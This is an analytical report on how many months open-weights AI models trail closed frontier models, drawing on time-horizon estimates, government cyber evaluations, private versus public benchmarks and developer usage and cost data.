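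Epoch's index (ECI) gives a rough check on Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with about one doubling of the time horizon. Mozilla lists a 5-point gap between open and closed models on 1 September 2026, which would make the closed models' horizon twice as long and the lag 5.5 months. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points for early 2026, which would make the closed models' horizon three times as long and the lag almost nine months. Mozilla's estimate is therefore plausible but towards the low end.

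### Whether open models are converging on closed ones

Mozilla also estimates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, because the gap of 0.8 doublings would shrink by about 0.075 doublings a month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5).

That forecast depends on a small difference between two uncertain rates. If each doubling time were wrong by 10% in the direction of the other, the wait would be more than two years. METR's own doubling times for leading models, which are nearly all closed, are shorter than Mozilla's:

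| Doubling time for closed models | Basis | When open models would catch up, at 3.9 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | Mozilla's fit | in 11 months |
| 4.3 months | METR, models since 2023 | in almost three years |
| 2.9 months | METR, models since 2024 | never, because the gap grows |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison because it covers nearly the same period for open and closed models. METR has measured open models only since 2025, so any open trend based on its results is short and recent. In that row, closed models improved faster than the open models in Mozilla's analysis. But METR gives no error range for its estimate of 2.9 months, and its estimate on the older tasks was 3.6 months, so the difference is not good evidence that open models are falling behind.

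Fithian's finding is another reason for doubt. The best closed model in METR's data in early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and the open models of the time probably had shorter ones. Some may have been in or near the range where extra minutes add little difficulty. Their horizons could have doubled quickly there without an unusual gain in ability, and would grow more slowly once they passed half an hour.

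METR's data neither support nor rule out a forecast of convergence within a year. They include only a handful of open models from March to November 2025, too few to estimate a reliable growth rate, and the forecast would need that rate to hold until the middle of 2027.

### Cyber tests as a second series

Government institutes have tested open models on long tasks more regularly than METR has, because they want to know when anyone will be able to download a model with dangerous hacking skills. These tests resemble agentic coding in that a model works through a command line for many steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. But they cover a narrower subject, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results.

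In late 2025 the gap between open models and the frontier was wide. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking on two public sets of security tasks. Kimi scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench, against 65.6 for GPT-5, and 40.0 on Cybench, against 73.5 for GPT-5. OpenAI's open-weights gpt-oss scored lower than Kimi on CVE-Bench but higher on Cybench.

AISI's lag estimate of four to seven months, published in July 2026, combines two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. Models get five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second is the cyber range, a simulated company network where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, which is longer than METR's tasks could reliably measure. Each model gets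 ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the narrow tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the range it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the frontier in cyber skills even then.

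Both open models were further behind on the long test, as expected if errors compound. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. GLM-5.2's runs tracked those of Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like the effect of one obstacle than a steady build-up of errors.

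AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but the open models cost much less to run. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. A comparison at equal cost would have been more favorable to the open models. AISI also made no special effort to maximize their performance, and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do.

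Epoch AI made a separate estimate in October with its cybersecurity index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weights models. Its score of 160 falls between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The closed frontier had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

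Epoch's estimate of the lag looks longer than AISI's because Epoch counts to the month of its analysis, while AISI counts to the open model's release. GLM-5.3 came out in August, when GPT-5.4 was about five months old and GPT-5.5 about four, so Epoch's lag is four to five months by AISI's method.

### Kimi K3 and exploit development

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and the main result was much worse for open models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (CAISI, 2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top US models averaged 76.2%. The leading models reached the most serious outcome the benchmark grades on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

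The institutes also ran The Last Ones:

| Result on The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 runs | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |

A dash means the value is unconfirmed. Ten runs is a small sample, but chance alone would produce a difference as large as 1 against 7 only about one time in fifty. If steps succeed independently and with equal probability, a model that finishes one run in ten has about a 93% chance of success at each step, and one that finishes six or seven in ten has a 98% to 99% chance. A difference of five or six percentage points per step is therefore enough to make a model complete the attack usually rather than occasionally.

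The 44-point gap on ExploitBench is consistent with a lag of a few months. It is a difference in scores, measured against the newest closed models, which had just improved sharply. AISI described the April results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as some of the largest advances it had seen. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before those advances. The assessment doesn't name the US models behind the average, so the gap can't be converted into months.

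Kimi K3 may also have been unusually weak at this kind of work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, whose safety filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, Kimi K3 would have learned little about advanced hacking. This explanation is plausible, but the test scores alone can't confirm it. The institutes switched off such safeguards on the US models they tested, so the 76% measures skills that ordinary customers could not fully use. CAISI says its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

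### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot's next model did much better on whole attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two on three new ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones. AISI treats Mythos 5, which is from June 2026, as the closed frontier of that month, though it is not Anthropic's most capable model. Martin (2026) points out in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, while Moonshot can't control who uses Kimi.

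Data Governance Signal reports in *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on one range in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. Kimi also completed a harder version once. Neither model completed the hardest range.

"Comparable" is a loose term here because each model had only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%, so one model could be considerably better than the other.

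If we take the match at face value, the lag was between four and just over five months when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It could be longer if an earlier closed model would have done as well on the new ranges. If Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, would have done so, the lag was almost seven months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

| Test | Open-weights model | Closed model at about the same level | Lag at release of the open model |
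|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

The cyber results are also a test of Mozilla's two growth rates. If the ratio of 1.74 describes September 2026, when Mozilla published it, the rates imply a lag of about nine months in September 2025. That fits the six to ten months AISI found for open models released between January and September 2025. For November 2026, the rates imply a lag of about three and a half months, slightly less than Kimi K3.1 Pro's. The cyber lag seems to have shrunk between 2025 and the middle of 2026, but there is no clear sign that it has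 shrunk since.

On Raschka's general index, the same Kimi model's lag on the same date is 64 days, about half its lag on the cyber ranges. The difference may reflect task length, since cyber ranges are longer and less forgiving than most of the tests in that index. Moonshot also reduced the model's hacking skills before releasing the weights. If that contributed to the difference, the cyber lag overstates how far behind the model would be on an equally long coding job.

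## Why private tests show a larger gap than public ones

Once a benchmark is published, its tasks can end up in the training data of the models it tests. Private benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because their tasks are unpublished, and open-weights models have tended to look further behind on them. In May 2026, a comparison of 17 benchmarks put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. That same month CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of two.

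Both results suggest that familiar public tests make open models look better than they are. But private tests also tend to be harder and cover different subjects, which accounts for some of the difference. Evidence specific to coding is limited.

### A comparison of 17 benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle and colleagues, 2026) compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones, using data almost entirely from Epoch AI's collection. The study was posted on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Ihle also runs one of the private tests, WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

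For each benchmark, the study sets a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses each one to when the first open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. If the same two models set the gap at several thresholds on one benchmark, the study counts the pair once. The 17 benchmarks gave about 110 data points, and the study draws one smoothed curve through the private ones and another through the public ones.

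The method works only if the testers ran the models most likely to be the first to cross each threshold, and they often had not. The authors had Claude Opus 4.7 judge every case and reject those where an untested model would probably have changed the gap a lot. They overruled some of its rejections, but none of its acceptances.

Both curves are lowest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have risen since. An analysis of Chinese open models alone gives nearly the same result back to July 2024. The private and public groups share no benchmarks, so the similar shapes are some evidence that the gap really grew. The study came out before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it can't show whether the gap kept growing.

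The private figure of 8 to 10 months is also measured slightly differently from the backward-looking lag that Epoch and Raschka use. Suppose closed models reached 40% on a test in January, 45% in March and 50% in May, and an open model jumps from 35% to 50% in July. By the backward-looking measure, the open model is two months behind, because closed models first reached 50% in May. The study instead counts the delay at each of the three scores, which gives six, four and two months, for an average of four.

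One of the study's data points shows this effect by recording a gap of about ten months closed by Kimi K2.5, although Ihle and colleagues told a reader that the model itself was less than ten months behind. They count such gaps to compare the present fairly with earlier years. The method is reasonable for that purpose, but it makes the figures longer than the usual lag. The effect is stronger on tests that have been tried on few open models, because each new open model then tends to cross several thresholds at once. If private tests cover fewer open models than public ones do, this alone would add to the private gap.

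### Private tests differ in other ways

The study has no pairs of similar tests of which one is public and the other private:

| Subject | Private benchmarks | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4 | GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME |
| Coding and long tasks | WeirdML, METR time horizons | Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench |
| Science and general knowledge | none | GPQA Diamond, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam |
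| Puzzles and trick questions | SimpleBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | none |
| Long documents | FictionLiveBench | none |

The public mathematics tests range from school word problems to competition questions, while FrontierMath goes up to research level. An open model that is weak at research mathematics would trail further on the private tests even if no model had been trained on the public ones. The paper reports the largest gap in reasoning, but all three of its reasoning benchmarks are private, so its results don't show whether the gap comes from the subject or from the tests being private.

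Only four of the 17 benchmarks are close to agentic coding. One of them is METR's time horizon, on which a reader commenting on the study puts Kimi K2 at 58 minutes in November 2025, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That closed model was about eight and a half months old at the time. This lag fits the range for private tests, but it is a single result from over a year ago.

Several flaws in the data probably make the gap on private tests look too large. One is that the first model past a threshold often got there with a lucky score, and benchmarks usually run more closed models than open ones. Suppose four closed models and one open model all have a true success rate of 48%, and chance typically moves a score by three points. The open model has about a 25% chance of scoring 50% or more, but the chance that at least one of the four closed models does so is about 68%. A closed model would then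 tend to reach 50% first, even though the closed models are no better.

Hosting is another reason. Like METR, the people who run WeirdML and FrontierMath test open models through outside hosts that promise not to keep the data. If a host sets up a model badly, the model's score drops, and the fault can be hard to notice.

Tasks from four of the eight private benchmarks have also reached closed developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. ARC Prize, which runs the two ARC-AGI tests, calls their tasks "semi-private" because testers send them through commercial APIs. Closed developers receive these questions on their own servers, while questions for open models go to outside hosts. If closed developers gained anything from this access, their models crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have.

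The public gap, by contrast, may look too small, because the first open model to pass each threshold on Humanity's Last Exam did so with a self-reported score. The real difference between private and public tests is therefore probably smaller than the nearly twofold one the study found.

The paper suggests that open models may be even further behind on real work than on private tests, because large closed developers have more varied data and more business customers, and care less about benchmark scores. This is labeled as speculation, and the paper's data don't test it.

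### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro avoids two of these problems. CAISI (2026) ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and kept the model's earlier reasoning in context as it worked. It then reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to check that the model was running correctly. The model answers GPQA questions one at a time, though, so this check could miss a fault that appears only in long agent runs. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw any results.

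According to CAISI, DeepSeek's technical report suggests that V4 Pro is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But on CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree mainly about which tests to count. In CAISI's own runs, V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, against 91% for Opus 4.6, and beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. It fell behind on tests that DeepSeek's report left out. It scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, against 63% for Opus 4.6, and it also trailed on hacking and on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private. A developer can get a flattering comparison just by choosing the tests its model does best on, even if the training data contains no test tasks.

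CAISI combined the results with item response theory and expressed them as Elo scores, on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

factor in the odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

| Model | Elo score | Lead over V4 Pro | Factor in the odds | Success on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 460 | 14 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 199 | 3.1 | 76% |
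| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | −51 | 0.75 | 43% |

Given the published error ranges, the factor for GPT-5.5 is probably between 11 and 18. It applies to a single task, and the difference in overall scores is usually much smaller. Suppose both models always pass a third of a test and always fail another third. On the remaining third, V4 Pro passes half the tasks and GPT-5.5 passes 93%. Their total scores would be 50% and 64%, and the odds implied by those scores would differ by a factor of only 1.8.

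The eight-month figure also covers more than coding. CAISI gave five fields equal weight, so software engineering counts for a fifth of the result, the same as abstract puzzles.

### SWE-bench Verified and PortBench

For coding, the closest comparison is between CAISI's two software tests, SWE-bench Verified and PortBench. SWE-bench Verified uses problem reports from 12 projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The reports and the fixes that maintainers accepted are public on GitHub. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new version passes.

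The results below come from the V4 Pro evaluation and from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 74% | 44% | 30 |
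| GPT-5.4 mini | closed | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 75% | 42% | 34 |

V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 points behind on the private one. Its gap with Opus 4.6 grows from 5 points to 16. These differences could mean that V4 Pro learned the public test, but they don't prove it.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scores almost exactly the same as V4 Pro on both SWE-bench and PortBench. Opus 4.8 drops 26 points from SWE-bench to PortBench, nearly as much as V4 Pro. A large drop is therefore not specific to open models. PortBench seems to separate strong models from weaker ones much more sharply than SWE-bench does, whoever made them. GPT-5.4 mini may also have been trained too heavily on popular tests, but that would mean closed models have this problem too.

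Faulty tasks could also make the gap on SWE-bench look smaller. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks have problems, even though three people had checked each one. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, GPT-5.5's odds of success on the rest would be about twice V4 Pro's, compared with 1.5 times across all tasks. On PortBench the factor is 4.5, so faulty tasks would explain only part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

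A larger gap in points also doesn't have to mean a longer lag. V4 Pro scored below Opus 4.6 on both tests, so it was at least two months behind on each. On SWE-bench, CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking lists GPT-5 at 63%, 11 points below V4 Pro's later score. If CAISI ran the test the same way both times, V4 Pro was less than eight and a half months behind on it. CAISI's two tables have no PortBench score for GPT-5 or any other closed model from 2025, so they can't show whether the lag in months is longer on PortBench.

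CAISI's SWE-bench scores are best compared with each other. CAISI measured Kimi K2 Thinking at 56%, while Moonshot had reported 71%. CAISI says its results on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token limits. The difference is therefore not in itself evidence that Moonshot exaggerated.

### GLM-5.2 and the models after it

Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI measured it at 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. The 19-point gap to Opus 4.8 is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. CAISI found GLM-5.2 clearly weaker even than Opus 4.6, which was four months old when GLM-5.2 came out, but still considered GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weights model for coding at the time.

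Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months, two months shorter than V4 Pro's. The improvement is doubtful, because GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored similarly on almost every test they shared. GLM-5.2 was 2 points lower on PortBench and 2 points higher on SWE-bench, both within the margin of error. It clearly led only on a hacking test, by 7 points.

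CAISI's July assessment also left out ARC-AGI-2, which had been the only test in one field in April and on which V4 Pro did badly. If the April assessment had left it out too, V4 Pro's lag might have been shorter than eight months.

CAISI's later assessments provide little information about coding. It tested Kimi K3 with AISI in July 2026 and GLM-5.3 in September, but both reports were about hacking skills. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists no general assessment of Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro among its updates. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to be the newest open model with a published PortBench score. A score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be especially useful because its results on other coding tests are so uneven.

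### Memorised answers, practice for the test or narrow training

There are three common explanations for why open models would do worse on private tests.

The first is contamination, meaning that test tasks were in the training data. If the Tokyo shop's date fault were a public benchmark task, a model might have seen the repaired code in training and could reproduce it without working out the cause. Epoch AI notes that contamination was one of OpenAI's reasons for giving up SWE-bench Verified. But closed models are exposed to the same public web, so contamination makes the gap look smaller only if open models gained more from it, perhaps because their developers filter their data less carefully.

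The second explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. A developer can remove every test task from the training data and still train on thousands of similar ones, or keep whichever version of the model scores best on the benchmark. The model really does get very good at repairing small faults in Python projects, but its score on those repairs is no longer a good measure of how well it does other programming.

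The third explanation is narrower training. A developer with less computing power, less varied data or fewer business customers may train its model on fewer kinds of work, even if it isn't targeting a benchmark. The model then does well on common tasks and worse on unusual ones. Kimi K3 may be an example, since The Decoder suggests it learned partly from Claude models that refuse to help with hacking.

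A tester could tell these explanations apart by running the same open and closed models on new tasks and checking whether the gap grows compared with an established public test. The table shows what each explanation predicts:

| New tasks | Contamination | Tuning | Narrower training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported in the same Python projects after training ended | gap grows | little change | little change |
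| Common programming work in an unfamiliar test format | gap grows | gap grows | little change |
| Unusual programming work | gap grows | gap grows | gap grows |

PortBench belongs in the last row, so its results can't settle the question. The experiment in the first row would be the most informative because it changes only the date of the tasks. It would also be fairly easy to run, since people report new problems in those projects all the time.

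Tests on code that was never public would also help. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports how models performed on code licensed from real businesses, with problems such as billing and tax calculations. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. Memorised repairs can't explain a good score on this benchmark, but it has only ten tasks, so a single task can move a model's score by up to ten points.

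Narrower training best explains the existing results, at least for V4 Pro. Contamination can't lower a score on a private test, only raise one on a public test, so something else must explain V4 Pro's weak results on puzzles, hacking and PortBench. These tasks have little in common except that they are unlike the usual benchmarks. Tuning probably also plays a part, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's large improvement on Terminal-Bench 4.0 hardly carried over to scientific programming.

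The cause matters to someone choosing a model. If it is contamination, a model's public score overstates its ability even at ordinary Python repairs. If it is tuning or narrow training, the model may do those repairs well but disappoint at moving an old program to a new language.

### A government that grades a rival's models

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the administration treats China as a competitor in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI likely has its own political agenda. It adds that CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady.

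Outsiders can't see PortBench's tasks, so they can't check them for the kinds of fault that Epoch and OpenAI found in SWE-bench. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description, but the July assessment of GLM-5.2 described the test in two sentences and didn't give the number of tasks or name the languages. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST is setting up another programme that will grade models on exclusive data, which will raise the same objection.

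Political control over what CAISI publishes may be a bigger problem than the tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) urged the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. CAISI did publish the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that CAISI had lost one head after four days and the next after three months. He also complained that it no longer published results on censorship in Chinese models.

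Even honestly reported results can mislead if others go unpublished. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In Ihle and colleagues' data, open developers came closest to the frontier with R1, so a reader of CAISI's reports at the time would have missed the strongest evidence that the gap was small.

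However, not all of CAISI's findings favour American companies. It reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Not everyone in the US government wants the gap to look large, either. Khanna said Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind, and in November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) rejected the assumption that they are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Both were arguing that the threat from China is urgent, which a short lag would support.

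The strongest support for CAISI's V4 Pro result is Epoch AI's capability index, which independently gives almost the same lag, eight and a half months. That index includes many public benchmarks, so a long lag can show up without private tests. Covering a wide range of subjects may matter as much as keeping the tasks private.

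## What developers find when they use open models for coding

In June 2026, Nathan Lambert decided that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weights model to match what Claude Opus 4.5 did in a coding harness at the start of the year. He had used it inside Claude Code to help write course material, and it felt right to him as a general agent. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he counts 204 days between the release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and that of GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026.

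That is almost seven months, within the six to nine months that Lambert says many people estimate for the lag between American closed models and Chinese open ones. But the software company Databricks tested GLM-5.2 on its own code and found it level with Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out only 19 days before GLM-5.2's weights. Other developers tried open models and still preferred closed ones for difficult work. The lag that developers find varies at least as widely as the lag measured by benchmarks, and much depends on the kind of work and how serious a failed attempt would be.

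### When a model becomes worth using

Lambert's 204 days separate the dates on which a closed and an open model became good enough for the same kind of work. Near that threshold, a small improvement can matter a lot. Suppose a code change takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. Instructing a model and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and if the result is wrong, the developer does the job by hand anyway. For a model with success rate p, the average time is

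30 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes

At a 45% success rate, the total time comes to 63 minutes, so using the model wastes time. Raising the rate to 55% would look like ordinary progress on a benchmark, but it cuts the total to 57 minutes, and the model starts to save time.

The threshold shows when an open model became good enough, but not how good it was. GLM-5.2 may have passed it by a wide margin, in which case the lag at its actual level is shorter than 204 days. On the Intelligence Index, it was 3.4 months behind. An earlier open model may also have passed the threshold without Lambert noticing, since he had not yet tried recent rivals such as GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1 came out in early April, so if it was already good enough, the gap was about four and a half months.

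Developers' standards also rise. As thezvi points out in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, open models become good enough for more jobs only if the jobs stay the same. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old, based on data from the hosting company Vercel. Teams that switch this often may not stay satisfied for long with a model at the level of Opus 4.5.

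### Reports and tests on real code

Users disagreed about GLM-5.2 in the reactions thezvi collected. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard found it at least as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Another user compared it with Opus 4.8 on a series of jobs and found it good at puzzle-like programming but poor at real problems. He said it cost him more than Opus when he counted his own time. thezvi estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier, leaving out its missing features and Anthropic's Mythos-class models.

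Such reports are hard to weigh because people choose their own tasks and seldom give both models the same starting point. One user had GLM-5.2 set up custom error pages for a server cluster, which took two hours and cost $7.32. Opus 4.8 had failed at the job the day before, but GLM-5.2 had found Opus's abandoned attempt in the project's history, which gave it an example of an approach that didn't work.

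Schmalbach, in *Kimi K3 Is Already Close to Claude on a Real Coding Task*, avoided this by giving three models identical copies of a private project with the history removed. The models had to write a program that checks articles against a list of required facts, and connect it to an existing system. Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all passed his eight acceptance checks. He then tried four harder cases. Sol passed all four, and Kimi K3 and Fable 5 passed one each. Kimi K3's program failed to reject contradictory settings that asked for at least ten words and at most one. Fable 5's program accepted a date split across two lines when the settings required an exact match. This is good evidence that Kimi K3 can finish a feature in an unfamiliar project, but one task isn't enough to rank the models.

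Databricks ran a larger test, built from its engineers' actual coding tasks (Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*). The tasks were changes the company had already merged, in more than ten programming languages, and a model's version had to pass automated tests (Vaughan, 2026, *Databricks' Internal Coding Benchmark*). According to The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine*, GLM-5.2 was statistically on par with Opus 4.8 and much cheaper per task, so Databricks chose it as its developers' everyday model.

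By contrast, Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 19 points on CAISI's private PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another language. Changing an established codebase is probably closer to most developers' daily work, but it may also be too easy to reveal a difference between the two models. Databricks hosts open models for its customers, which gives it an interest in the result, but it also sells access to Claude and GPT models. Its decision to rely on GLM-5.2 for its own engineering is stronger evidence than a favourable blog post would be.

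### Votes, tokens and dollars

On Code Arena, people compare web pages without knowing which models built them, so price and reputation don't influence their votes. Willison (2026) notes in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that GLM-5.2 ranked second there in June, behind Fable 5. It did so even though it can't process images and so couldn't look at the pages it built. Kimi K3 took first place in July. But voters mostly judge how a page looks and works, and a good-looking page can have code that a maintainer would reject. On Arena's separate ranking of agents, GLM-5.2 came tenth.

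Usage figures cover far more work. OpenRouter and Vercel run gateways, services that give customers access to many developers' models through one connection. The table combines figures from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) with three months of Vercel data. The Vercel data come from the company's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

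| Gateway and period | Open-weights share of tokens | Open-weights share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73% to 78% | just over a quarter |

The token shares overstate how many jobs open models do. An agent resends its history at every step, so the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. A few long agent runs can use more tokens than hundreds of short questions.

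Price also explains much of the growth. OpenRouter's average price per token fell by 84% between January and late November, and the company estimates that switching to cheaper open-weights models caused 28% of the fall, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). A customer may choose an open model because it's as good as a closed one, or because it's good enough and much cheaper.

Spending is a better indicator of quality than token volume. Developers can switch models on Vercel's gateway with a one-line change, yet Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money spent on coding agents in July, while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens. Many customers evidently thought Claude was worth several times the price for at least some of their work.

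GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were the first open models to win a noticeable share of spending on Vercel. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, so low prices alone can't explain their share. But some teams may have tried GLM-5.2 because US export controls had made Fable 5 unavailable for three weeks in June.

Neither gateway's data includes the subscriptions and contracts that customers buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against reading Vercel's figures as market share for a similar reason. Tokens and dollars also don't show whether anyone kept the code. To find that out, researchers would have to count how many of each model's changes a team merged and how many it later undid.

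Some commercial coding products already run on open weights. Z.ai sells a GLM Coding Plan for $10 to $160 a month, and its subscribers got GLM-5.2 three days before the weights came out. Moonshot offers Kimi Code. Developers can also connect a closed company's harness to an open model on a hosting service such as Fireworks, as Lambert did.

### The cost of a finished task

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per finished job. If attempts are independent, a model with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average, so

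cost per finished task = (tokens per attempt × price per token) / p

The figures in this example are invented:

| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average price per million tokens | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per finished task | $1.25 | $1.60 |
| The same, with $10 of a developer's time to check each attempt | $13.75 | $21.60 |

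The open model's tokens are 60% cheaper, but a finished task costs 28% more. When the developer's time is included, a finished task costs 57% more, token prices have little effect on the total, and the open model would need a success rate of about 79% to break even. Retrying doesn't help with a task the model can't do at all, so the formula tends to underestimate the weaker model's cost.

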